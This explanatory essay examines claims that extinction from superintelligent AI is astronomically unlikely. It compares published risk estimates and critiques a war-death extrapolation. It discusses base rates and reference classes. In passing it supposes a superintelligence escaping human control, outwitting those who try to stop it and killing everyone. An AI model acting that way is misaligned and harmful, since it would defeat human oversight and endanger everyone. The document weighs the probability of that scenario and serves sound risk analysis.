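# Claims that extinction from superintelligent AI is astronomically unlikely, and the objections to them

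## What is claimed, and how small the numbers are

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some computer scientists and philosophers, and many people who build AI, think such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction. Published estimates of the probability range from zero to above 99%. Some arguments for low estimates rest on the record of past disasters, and others on doubts about whether superintelligence will arrive or could kill everyone if it did. The people who most often answer these arguments are existential-risk researchers, who study how humanity might lose its future and how likely that is.

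The disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team (alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims people intend), publicly agreed. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", he wrote in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. He was talking about future systems; Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, backed the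 warning without giving a number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quoted him as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

Others thought this was nonsense. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, granted that Coxon had helped show what people inside the companies believe, but complained of a "constant focus on absurd end-of-the-world fantasies". Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried "at all", and called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "completely deluded".

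The disagreement between the two sides is harder to define than it looks. Marcus denies in his headline that AI will kill everyone by 2030, while Hubinger is talking about the decade ending in 2036. The word "absurd" is also vague, because someone who uses it could mean a probability of one in a hundred or one in a trillion. Defending those two figures takes very different arguments.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, such as a world in which people survive but never again decide anything important. A societal collapse is a rapid and lasting loss of population, institutions and economic capacity that leaves survivors. A collapse could become an existential catastrophe if the survivors never recovered, but most people who worry about collapse are worried about the collapse itself.

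People use p(doom) informally to mean their estimate of the probability of AI disaster, but they define disaster differently. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, say the term typically refers to human extinction within the 21st century. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *List of p(doom) values*, counts social collapse after a large cyberattack as one possible meaning and warns that people often leave out the time horizon. Christiano's 2023 estimate of about 50% covered every way humanity might irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The figure looks far more alarming than it is if it's compared with an estimate of literal extinction.

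All of these numbers are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief stated as probabilities. A base rate is how often an event has happened among past cases of the same kind, such as the share of 40-year-olds who die in a year. A prior is the probability a person holds before taking a particular body of evidence into account, and it often comes from a base rate. There is no base rate for superintelligent AI killing everyone, because there are no past cases, so anyone who wants to start from one has to borrow it from something else, such as wars or earlier technologies.

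Readers can mistake a credence for a measured failure rate. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* illustrates the difference with aircraft. If Boeing's head of safety announced a 10% chance that the next generation of planes would end in catastrophe, nobody would board, because in aviation such a figure would come from testing. Inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent. That makes the estimate less firm but no lower, and someone who is very unsure whether a plane will crash shouldn't board it either.

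### Low, negligible, or unknowable

People who dismiss the risk may be making any of three claims. They may think its probability is astronomically low, which here means many orders of magnitude below one in a million. They may think it is negligible, meaning too small to affect what anyone should do. Or they may think nobody can estimate it.

Whether a risk is negligible depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as the probability. Elon Musk puts the chance that AI ends humanity at 10% or 20% but builds AI anyway because "the probable positive scenario outweighs the negative scenario", as quoted in TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the companion website to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that a 5% chance of killing every human being is already far more than enough to justify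 shutting down the whole field.

The economists Growiec and Prettner use a formal model to ask how much a benevolent planner would pay to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. They find that the planner would pay a great deal even when the risk is low, and might refuse to develop AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero. The result depends on how the model values wealth. If extra wealth keeps adding to wellbeing without limit, the gain from a successful AI can outweigh the loss from extinction, though even then the planner pays heavily for safety.

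Some arguments for setting the risk aside do not rely on a probability estimate. In a public debate on AI, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms such as misinformation and bias. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on that event, replies that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, and climate change would be a distraction from obesity. The reply seems right on this narrow point. Distraction is a good objection only if the risk is small or attention is very scarce, and the size of the risk is what is in dispute.

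People at both ends of the range say that nobody can estimate the risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that anyone who gives such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", though he gives one himself. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, once offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anybody had a good estimate. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) only that "It's not zero", which is consistent with nearly every proposed figure.

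The view that the risk is unknowable conflicts with the claim that it is astronomically low. Putting an event's probability below one in a billion means claiming to know a great deal about it, and a person who thinks the matter unknowable lacks that knowledge. Concluding that we should ignore the risk because nobody knows its probability also requires a premise about how to act when nobody knows. People often draw that conclusion without one, and I suspect this explains a good deal of the confidence that the risk is low.

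### From decades to years

Figures for different periods need converting before anyone can compare them. Suppose the chance of an event is p in each year, given that it has not happened yet. The chance of getting through n years without it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that it happens at some point in those years is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A risk P over n years converts to a constant yearly risk p by the formula p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). Hubinger's 10% over ten years comes to 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05% a year. When the risks are tiny, P ≈ np, so a yearly risk of one in ten million is about one in a million over a decade.

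That last figure comes from Vasco Grilo, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with money and time. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) guessed that the annual risk of extinction over the next ten years is 10^-7. Hubinger's yearly figure is about 105,000 times as large.

The formula assumes the same risk every year, and hardly anyone believes that about AI. Hubinger thinks today's models pose little danger, so most of his 10% must fall in the later years, after systems have become much more capable. His 1% a year is an average, useful for comparison. Extending it over a century would give 65%, but that would attribute to him a claim he hasn't made, since the danger might pass once people had built a superintelligence and survived it.

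Conditional estimates are harder to compare. Greg Colbourn, who took the other side of Grilo's bet, put the chance of doom at about 90% *given* artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people in every area. An unconditional figure requires multiplying by the chance that the system arrives in the period. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, and a 50% chance of killing everyone soon after if it does, gets 10%, the same as Hubinger's estimate.

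### What individuals have said

Hinton usually puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10–20%, according to The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?*. ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders* records that Musk gave a timeframe of five to ten years when Senator Ted Cruz pressed him in March 2025. The yearly figures below come from the formula above.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Period | Per year, on average | Source |
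|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (2026) | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | above 1% | Marcus |
| Elon Musk (2025) | 10–20% | annihilation of humanity | 5–10 years | 1–4% | ControlAI |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years | 0.4–0.7% | The Conversation |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none given | – | Axios |
| Yann LeCun (reported 2024) | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none given | – | TechRadar |
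| Vasco Grilo (2024) | 0.0001% | human extinction from any cause | 10 years | 0.00001% | Grilo |

LeCun's entry is the least reliable. In April 2024, TechRadar attributed the 0.01% ceiling to him without quoting him or giving a time period, and described the risk as "less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". That description doesn't match the number. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk from asteroids and comets at about one in a million over a century, which is a hundred times smaller than 0.01%. A 2022 estimate by Salotti, for extinction alone, is 2.2 × 10^-12 per century. LeCun's ceiling is therefore one in ten thousand if the number is taken literally, or something nearer one in 450 billion if the asteroid comparison is.

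In September 2026 Axios reported LeCun's view that any guess is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim than his earlier one about asteroids. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe through nuclear war at one in a thousand over a century, and a nuclear war that killed enormous numbers of people without ending the species would presumably be even more likely. LeCun may not have meant to revise his earlier claim, and he may never have had a precise number in mind.

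Grilo's 10^-7 covers extinction from every cause, so his figure for AI can be no higher and may be lower. He calls it a guess. Elsewhere he has compared the ten-year risk to his own chance of being killed by lightning over the same period.

### Does anyone defend an astronomical figure?

Hardly anyone claims that the probability of extinction from superintelligent AI is astronomically low. Grilo's estimate of one in a million over a decade is very low, but it is at the upper limit of what counts as "astronomically low". LeCun's estimate of 0.01% is a hundred times higher.

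There are two partial exceptions. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has put the risk at zero. Grady Booch, a software engineer, has likened it to the chance that all the oxygen in his room moves to one corner and suffocates him. An ordinary room holds something like 10^26 oxygen molecules. If each has a one-in-eight chance of being in that corner, the chance that all of them are there together is (1/8)^(10^26), a decimal point followed by roughly 10^26 zeros. But Andreessen was flatly denying the risk and Booch was making a comparison, and neither figure comes from a calculation about AI.

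Grilo is the person best placed to defend such a number, having calculated from the record of past wars an annual risk of extinction through war of 6.36 × 10^-14. When the researcher Stephen Clare objected that a probability so small suggested a mistake, Grilo stood by it as a prior for war but conceded the point for AI. He agreed with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that an annual extinction risk that low "would not make sense", and said that the risk of AI killing everyone belonged in a separate analysis. His guess of 10^-7 for all causes is more than a million times his figure for war.

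The difference affects what people should do. With about eight billion people alive, a yearly risk of 6.36 × 10^-14 amounts to about one expected death every two thousand years, which can be ignored without further argument unless one gives enormous weight to future generations. At 10^-7 the expected toll is 800 deaths a year, and at Hubinger's rate it is more than 80 million. Eight hundred deaths a year is not obviously negligible, so Grilo needs a further argument to set it aside. His argument is that donations now do more good by helping farmed animals, especially chickens, than by reducing existential risk.

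## Estimating extinction risk from the record of past wars and disasters

There are two ways to estimate the probability of human extinction from the past. The first uses how long humanity and other species have lasted, and gives a risk of around one in a million a year, which is small but not astronomically low. The second extrapolates from the number of people killed in past disasters to a disaster that kills everyone. Grilo's estimate of 6.36 × 10^-14 for war uses the second method, and it depends almost entirely on the curve chosen for the extrapolation.

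### Counting years without an extinction

The simplest counting method is Laplace's rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the 18th century to calculate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has happened S times in T trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next trial at

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

The formula follows from treating every frequency between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. In effect it adds one imaginary occurrence and one imaginary non-occurrence to the record, so an event that has never happened still gets a probability above zero. Toby Ord presented it at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, as a simple way to get a prior for unprecedented events. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If each of those years counts as a trial without an extinction, the rule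 gives a probability of extinction of 1/200,002, or about 5 × 10^-6, a year.

An estimate from Laplace's rule can depend on what counts as a trial. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) imagine a region that has gone ten years without an earthquake. If the whole decade is one trial, the chance of another decade without an earthquake is 2/3. If each year is a trial, the chance is 11/21, and it approaches 1/2 as the trials get shorter. Their corrected formula doesn't depend on the length of a trial. After T years without the event, it gives a chance of 1/(1 + t/T) that a further t years will pass without it.

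The correction hardly matters for humanity as a whole, because a year or a century is short beside 200,000 years, but the formula gives strange results for recent dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without ending humanity, so it puts the chance that they will do so next year at 1/82, or 1.2%, which hardly anyone believes. The figure is so high because the formula adds one imaginary extinction to a record of only 81 years. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule is a poor guide when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait.

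A different starting assumption can also make the estimate far smaller. Under Laplace's rule, an event that has never happened is certain to happen eventually. In 1932 the scientist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that allows for the possibility that it never will, which lowers the chance after T uneventful trials to 1/(T + 2)². For 200,000 years that is 2.5 × 10^-11, more than 100,000 times smaller than Laplace's figure. Haldane's rule suits natural extinction badly, since more than 99% of species have already gone extinct. But both calculations use the same record, so the whole gap between them comes from the starting assumption.

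Other species provide a real base rate. Biologists have long used a benchmark of one extinction per million species per year, which gives a typical species a 10^-6 chance of dying out in a given year. *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction* (De Vos, Joppa and colleagues, 2015) argues that the true rate is substantially lower. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) collects estimates for mammals that range from 0.023 to 1.8 extinctions per million species per year, though other biologists have criticised the method behind the lowest. Early human species and their close relatives seem to have died out somewhat faster than typical mammals. Their median duration in the fossil record is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps. Modern humans have a huge population, live almost everywhere and eat almost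 anything, so 10^-6 may well be too high for them.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also used humanity's survival to set a limit on the natural extinction rate. If that rate is a constant μ a year, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). If μ were 6.9 × 10^-5, or about 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. A rate of 1 in 87,000 would have given it a 10% chance, so the true rate is probably lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago lowers the 10% limit to 1 in 870,000. These are upper bounds, and the real risk could be a thousand times lower without the record looking any different.

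This calculation may understate the risk, because only species that survived can do it. If a species needs 200,000 years to develop science, every species that dates its own fossils will find a record at least that long, however dangerous its history was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found in their models that this bias is small, provided that science could have arrived early by luck. In their simplest model, it raises the strictest limit on the extinction rate by a factor of at most 1.2. This is because, if extinction rates had been very high, most of the few species that reached science would have done so quickly and would find a short record.

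The bias becomes severe only if early science was practically impossible. They find this implausible, partly because some African communities made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. That is rather indirect evidence about how soon science could have appeared. The agreement with mammal extinction rates is more reassuring, because the fate of other mammals has little to do with whether humans exist to study them.

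The bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk over human history, which excludes nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI. John F. Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk in 1962 was more than four times their loosest bound of 1 in 14,000. Even for natural dangers, the past record may slightly understate the risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite a caution from the risk researcher Seth Baum that the bound leaves out how natural threats interact with the fragile systems of modern civilisation. They still conclude that the natural risk is extremely low, and that the uncertainty about man-made risks is far greater.

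No survival record could establish a figure as low as Grilo's. Humanity would need to have survived for about 36 trillion years, more than two thousand times the age of the universe, for survival alone to give a 10% limit of 6.36 × 10^-14 a year. A probability that small has to come from a model of disaster sizes.

### Grilo's war calculation

Grilo was responding to Clare, who had put the chance of a war killing everyone this century at about 1%. Clare had extrapolated from past wars with a power law, a type of curve that makes enormous events relatively likely. Grilo suspected that other curves would give much lower figures, because an estimate of the risk from a severe solar storm had fallen a hundredfold when David Roodman replaced a power law with a more flexible curve.

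Grilo started with the number of combatants who died in each year from 1816 to 2014, as recorded by the Correlates of War project, a standard database of conflicts. The figures include deaths from disease and starvation, and leave out wars that killed fewer than 1,000 combatants in a year. He divided each year's deaths by the world population, which gave about 0.003% for the median year and 0.150% for the worst. He assumed that one civilian dies for every combatant, which raises the worst year's toll to 0.3% of the world population. A year of war would have to be about 330 times as deadly as that to kill everyone.

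Next he kept only the deadliest tenth of the years, those in which combatant deaths exceeded 0.0153% of the world population. He did this because a curve fitted to every year might miss how quickly the tail, the part of a distribution that covers the most extreme outcomes, thins out. This left about 20 of the 199 years, 12 of them from the two world wars.

He took the logarithms of these shares and used a computer program to fit 111 types of probability distribution to them. For each distribution, he calculated the probability that deaths would reach 100% in a year from the deadliest tenth, then multiplied it by 10%, the chance that a year belongs to that tenth, to get an extinction probability. He ranked the distributions by how closely they matched the data, kept the best 100, and took the median of their probabilities at each level of severity.

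| Share of humanity killed by war in one year | Median probability per year |
|---|---|
| at least 0.1% | 4.93% |
| at least 1% | 0.0499% |
| at least 10% | 3.47 × 10^-8 |
| 100% | 6.36 × 10^-14 |

The probability falls by a larger factor at each step, about 100 between the first two rows, 14,000 between the next two, and more than half a million between the last two. Taken at face value, the table means that a war kills a tenth of humanity within a year about once every 29 million years, and that roughly one such war in half a million goes on to kill everyone.

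The extinction estimate also depends on the assumed share of combatants, rather than civilians, among the dead. It rises to 9.02 × 10^-10 if combatants make up 10% of the dead and falls to 2.22 × 10^-15 if they make up 90%. If Grilo had used only his ten best-fitting curves, the median would have been zero.

A similar analysis of terrorist attacks gave him 4.35 × 10^-15 a year. He gives 3.38 × 10^-14 for supervolcanoes and 2.20 × 10^-14 for asteroids and comets. The asteroid and comet figure is Salotti's figure for a century divided by 100, and it comes from a model of impacts, so it doesn't have the weaknesses of an extrapolation from deaths. These figures are all consistent with the mammal base rate of 10^-6, because most species die out from other causes, such as gradual environmental change or competition with other species.

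### The choice of curve

Under a power law, the probability that a war reaches at least x deaths, given that it reaches at least x₀, is

P(at least x, given at least x₀) = (x / x₀)^(−α)

The smaller α is, the longer the tail. With α = 0.5, a war has a 10% chance of being at least a hundred times larger than x₀, and a 1% chance of being at least ten thousand times larger. Each further hundredfold increase in size makes a war only ten times less likely.

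Real wars seem to follow something like this, at least up to the size of the Second World War. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) gives an exponent of 1.53 for interstate wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. That exponent describes the density of the distribution and is one higher than α in the formula above, so α is about 0.53. The median war in the data caused 7,900 battle deaths, and the Second World War caused 16.6 million. A war that passes the threshold therefore has about a 1.6% chance of growing as large as the Second World War. Around 50 of the 95 wars passed it, so the expected number of wars that large is about 0.8, close to the one that occurred.

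Extending the same curve to eight billion battle deaths gives a probability of about 0.06% that a war above the threshold would kill that many people, or 0.03% for any war. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar figure, 3 in 10,000. Clare, who built on Braumoeller's work, estimated the risk at 0.95% over 77 years, or 0.0124% a year. Grilo got nearly the same annual figure, 0.0122%, by fitting a power law to his own data.

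He got a completely different answer from the generalised Pareto distribution, a family of curves that includes the power law as a special case. For the amount y by which an event exceeds some threshold, it gives

P(at least y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail behaves like a power law. If ξ is negative, the curve reaches zero at y = σ/|ξ|, and anything larger is impossible. Grilo's best fit had a negative ξ and ended somewhere short of everyone dying. Its extinction probability is therefore exactly zero.

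The data barely favour the generalised Pareto curve over the power law. On Grilo's measure, the first accounted for 99.8% of the variation and the second for 99.7%. The two curves nearly coincide up to the worst year on record and separate only beyond it. Across all 111 types of curve, the estimated annual risk of extinction ranged from zero to 2.95% under his preferred assumption about civilians.

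Such close fits are less impressive than they sound. The program compared each curve with a histogram, and Grilo set the number of bars to the square root of the number of data points. If he counted only the selected years, the histogram had four or five bars, which many curves can match. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studies the statistics of war, said Grilo's calculations "are fun, but they are not science". He told Grilo that a high score of this kind does not show a good fit for heavy-tailed data. Clauset would first test which distributions are statistically plausible, then combine those while allowing for error in their parameters.

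Grilo had theoretical reasons for preferring a thinner tail. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, the tails of many distributions approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold rises. Clauset objected that this holds only in the limit, and nobody can tell how close to the limit the record of wars is. Grilo also admits in a footnote that he fitted the logarithms of the deaths, and he thinks the result need not apply to them. The theorem also allows ξ to be positive, so it doesn't rule out a power law.

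His other reason is that a war cannot kill more people than exist. Under a power law, going from 800 million deaths to eight billion is exactly as likely as going from eight billion to 80 billion, and the second is impossible. The power law therefore has to fail somewhere, but it could hold until very near the world population. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, built this limit into their analysis of wars over the last 2,000 years. They converted the bounded death tolls into an equivalent distribution without a bound, estimated its tail, and converted back. Their estimate of the true average death toll was considerably larger than the average of the recorded wars, so a cap at the world population is compatible with a very fat tail below it.

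Whether the tail bends earlier depends on how wars work. Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, objected to Clare that a war would be unlikely to continue after killing 90% of the population. Some political scientists think that public pressure and the difficulty of organising a vast war would stop it much sooner. Clare and his co-author Rani Martin replied that weapons technology probably kept deaths below extinction in the 19th century but no longer does. They also conceded that, of the seven studies they reviewed that fitted a power law to battle deaths, only two had tried any other distribution, and both found alternatives that fitted well. Koehler's objection seems strong enough to show that a pure power law overestimates the risk, but it gives no reason to think it does so by a factor of a billion.

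### Clare's and Greenblatt's objections

Clare accepted that his own figure was too high but thought Grilo had overcorrected. He objected, among other things, to treating every year since 1816 as a draw from the same distribution. He argued that the Second World War was so large because machine guns, bombs and globalisation had changed what a war could do, and that technology has changed it again since. About a third of the wars in the data began before 1900.

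Grilo replied that war deaths as a share of population show no clear trend over the past 600 years, and that the means of killing have not always grown. For example, the area that nuclear weapons could destroy in a first strike has fallen by 89% since its peak in 1962. He added that he was estimating near-term risk, so he didn't need to assume that wars stay the same for centuries.

The statistics support him insofar as nobody has demonstrated a trend. Cirillo and Taleb found none in the intervals between very large conflicts. But a trend would also be hard to detect. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) points out that when sizes follow a power law, averages can drift for long periods in ways that look like a trend, so a run of small wars may be luck. More importantly, Clare's objection is about the largest war that could happen, and its size can increase without any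 change in the wars that do happen. Grilo's comparison with 1962 also starts from the peak. The capacity for destruction has grown enormously since 1816, when there were no nuclear weapons. Clare's argument is stronger, though it doesn't establish how large the correction should be.

Clare also objected to using deaths per year, because scholars of international relations normally count deaths per war and years of the same war are not independent of each other. Grilo used years to account for births. A war that killed eight billion people over a century would not end the species if enough children were born in that time, and the world population grew by 2.2% during the First World War and 4.9% during the Second. He also pointed out that under a power law the two methods give almost the same risk, 0.0122% and 0.0124% a year.

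That is a good answer for the power law, but Grilo only guesses that it carries over to other curves. The dependence between years still makes the result less trustworthy. Two wars supply 12 of about 20 data points, so he has much less independent evidence about extreme wars than the number of years suggests. Also, a war that killed 90% of people in one year could kill the survivors in the next, which would be a far smaller task than killing eight billion people in a single year.

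Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the most consequential objection, which was that Grilo should have used the mean of the different curves' results instead of the median. For the best 100 curves, the median is 6.36 × 10^-14 a year and the mean is 0.132% a year, about 20 billion times as high.

Grilo answered that a few extreme results dominate the mean. His first 33 curves average about 10^-13. Adding a 34th, which gives 0.0219%, raises the average to 6.45 × 10^-6, an increase of nearly eight orders of magnitude. He found it absurd that one curve out of 34 should have so much influence. He also noted that medians have outperformed means in combining forecasts on the forecasting website Metaculus, and that a mean barely changes when a very low estimate gets even lower. If one expert says 10%, the mean is about 5% whether a second expert says one in a thousand or one in ten thousand.

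These are good reasons for using a median to combine the opinions of forecasters, who are all trying to estimate the same probability and sometimes make wild errors. Grilo's curves are rival hypotheses about the world, and as he accepts, they cannot all be true. The probability of an event is then its probability under each hypothesis, weighted by the credence in that hypothesis and added up:

P(extinction) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

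Suppose one of a hundred sealed boxes contains a bomb that goes off when somebody opens the box, and the rest are empty. Someone who opens a box at random has a 1% chance of being blown up, although the median chance across the boxes is zero. Jaime Sevilla, whom Grilo asked for an opinion, also preferred the mean. He took the result to suggest that most of the uncertainty comes from the possibility of a fat tail, and that ruling it out should be the priority.

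Grilo's better argument is that the curves don't deserve equal weight. A simple mean of whatever distributions a software package includes is arbitrary, and 0.132% is not a serious estimate either. But unequal weights don't justify his number. The power law gives 0.0122% a year, so its weight would have to be below about one in two billion for it to add less than 6.36 × 10^-14 to the total. Giving the power law just a 1% chance of holding all the way up to extinction adds 1.2 × 10^-6 a year, which is close to the base rate of extinction for mammals.

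Later in the exchange, Grilo gave a stronger reason to doubt the high estimates. Any curve that gives an annual risk of at least 0.0122% also implies that a war that kills 10% of humanity in a year has at least a 14.8% chance of killing everyone, which he thought was far too high. Clare found this approach compelling and allowed that his own estimate might be about ten times too high. Checking this implied chance is a better test of a curve than goodness of fit, because people can judge it using what they know about weapons, shelters, remote islands and food stocks.

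The test counts against Grilo's figure as well. One of his curves implies a 1.44% chance of extinction after a 10% loss and an annual extinction risk of 3.41 × 10^-7, which is more than 300 times lower than the power law's but five million times higher than his preferred figure of 6.36 × 10^-14. To get that figure, the chance of extinction after a 10% loss has to be something like the one in half a million implied by his table. Grilo suspects that the true chance is many orders of magnitude below 14.8%, largely because he thinks extinction is much harder than killing 95% of people. The historical record can't show how much harder, because in two centuries wars never killed more than 0.3% of humanity in a year.

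Greenblatt also proposed trying the method on asteroids. A curve fitted to asteroid deaths over the past 200 years would make an impact that kills a billion people look almost impossible. Yet asteroids at least five kilometres across hit the Earth about once in six million years, according to estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Scientists know this from craters and astronomy, and could not have learned it from two centuries of deaths. Grilo replied that his war data come much closer to extinction. The worst year of war deaths is 2.5 orders of magnitude short of it, while the worst year of asteroid deaths is at least seven orders short. He is right about that, but a gap of 2.5 orders was still large enough for two curves that fit the war data almost equally well to give estimates of 0.0122% and zero.

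Grilo says his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude. He adds that if his method has a fundamental flaw, Clare's probably has it too, in which case people should rely on neither estimate and become more uncertain about the risk of war. But he also thinks it would take extraordinary evidence to justify giving a nuclear, biological or AI war a decent chance of causing extinction. This is hard to reconcile with his first claim, because if an estimate could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude, ordinary evidence should be enough to change it a lot.

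## Whether the past is a guide to something that has never happened

A reader asked Grilo whether his method would also show AI to be harmless. Cars, factory equipment and other machines kill people every year, but never more than a tiny share of the world population. A curve fitted to those deaths would make it look almost impossible for any machine, including an AI system, to kill everyone. Grilo agreed that it would be a mistake to judge AI this way. He thought past wars were a much better guide to future wars than car accidents were to AI, and that the best comparison for advanced AI was how species have gone extinct.

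A base rate is a guide to a new case only if that case resembles the old ones in whatever drives the outcome. Deaths on the road depend on traffic, speed and car design. If a superintelligence killed everyone, it would probably be because its aims conflicted with ours and it could outwit anyone who tried to stop it. Cars don't have aims or outwit people, so the rate of road deaths is a poor guide to this risk.

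Deaths caused by AI are hardly a better guide. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there have been too few to establish a trend. Any trend would probably imply a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe only present systems, and the people who worry about extinction are worried about future ones.

Even a large record of past events may not help much. Researchers have compiled records of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and the death tolls follow a power law. When titotal extrapolated it to the death of everyone, he got a three in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism over the next 50 years. He advises against taking this seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation goes seven beyond that. The exponent also moved between 1.5 and 3 during the period, as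 one would expect if the causes of terrorism were changing. Grilo's own figure for terrorism is about 2 × 10^-13 over 50 years, some 14,000 times lower than titotal's.

### The reference-class problem

A reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. Any event belongs to many reference classes, which can give very different rates. For example, a 40-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs with 40-year-olds, with smokers and with marathon runners. An insurer can collect data on people who are all three, but nobody can collect equivalent data for superintelligence.

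In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander shows that the base rate for extinction can vary widely depending on which past events are counted. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, so the base rate for inventions is about 0%. But about a dozen times in the human family, a more intelligent species succeeded a less intelligent one, and the older species disappeared each time, which gives a base rate of about 100%.

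Laplace's rule turns these counts into probabilities. The table adds two more classes. The number of failed predictions is only an illustration, since nobody has counted them.

| What AI is a case of | Record | Implied chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A major invention | 0 extinctions in about 100 | 1 in 102 per invention |
| A prediction that everyone will die | 0 correct out of, say, 1,000 | 1 in 1,002 per prediction |
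| A more intelligent successor species | 12 predecessors gone out of 12 | 13 in 14 per successor |
| A mass extinction | about one every 100 million years | 1 in a million per century |

None of these is obviously the right class. Most inventions do nothing unless somebody uses them, whereas people worry about superintelligence because it might act on its own. Mass extinctions have mostly come from things like asteroids and volcanoes, so their past rate doesn't reflect any risk added by companies competing to build superintelligence. Alexander's dozen successions are also doubtful evidence, because an older species may have disappeared by evolving into the newer one.

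Alexander borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this kind of exchange, in which each side answers the other's reference class with one it prefers. He thinks choosing between base rates is as hard as thinking about the question any other way. To decide whether AI is more like a printing press or a new species, we have to ask what it could do and what it would want, the questions the base rate was supposed to let us avoid.

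### Freitas-Groff's classes

Zach Freitas-Groff tried to be systematic in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He collected dozens of benchmarks for how likely superhuman AI would be to cause human extinction, grouped them into classes, and gave more weight to those he found more plausible. The table gives his estimates for the first fifty years of such a system, assuming one arrives.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
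|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0 | 0.056% | 0.0054% | 0.00037% |
| Newly capable species | 0 | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Harm from current AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.072% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in products | 0.00000002% | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.065% |

Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The averages range from about 0.03% to 4%, depending on the type of mean. The geometric mean gives much more weight to very small estimates than the arithmetic mean does.

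He gives most weight to the species class, where he starts from the fact that about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) went extinct shortly after humans arrived. As far as he knows, no other clever animals have caused anything similar, so he also divides this half by the number of great ape species (eight), which gives 6.25%, and by the number of primate species (450), which gives 0.11%. His estimates also depend on how fast a superintelligence would act. At the pace of a biological species, it would cause practically no extinctions in fifty years. If its pace depended on how much computation it performed, then in those fifty years it could do everything humans have done. He gives these two possibilities equal weight.

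All of this depends heavily on our own species and on which animals count as comparable to it. Freitas-Groff cites Joe Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. A gap in intelligence therefore isn't enough by itself to give one species control over another, and the record doesn't show how much more is needed.

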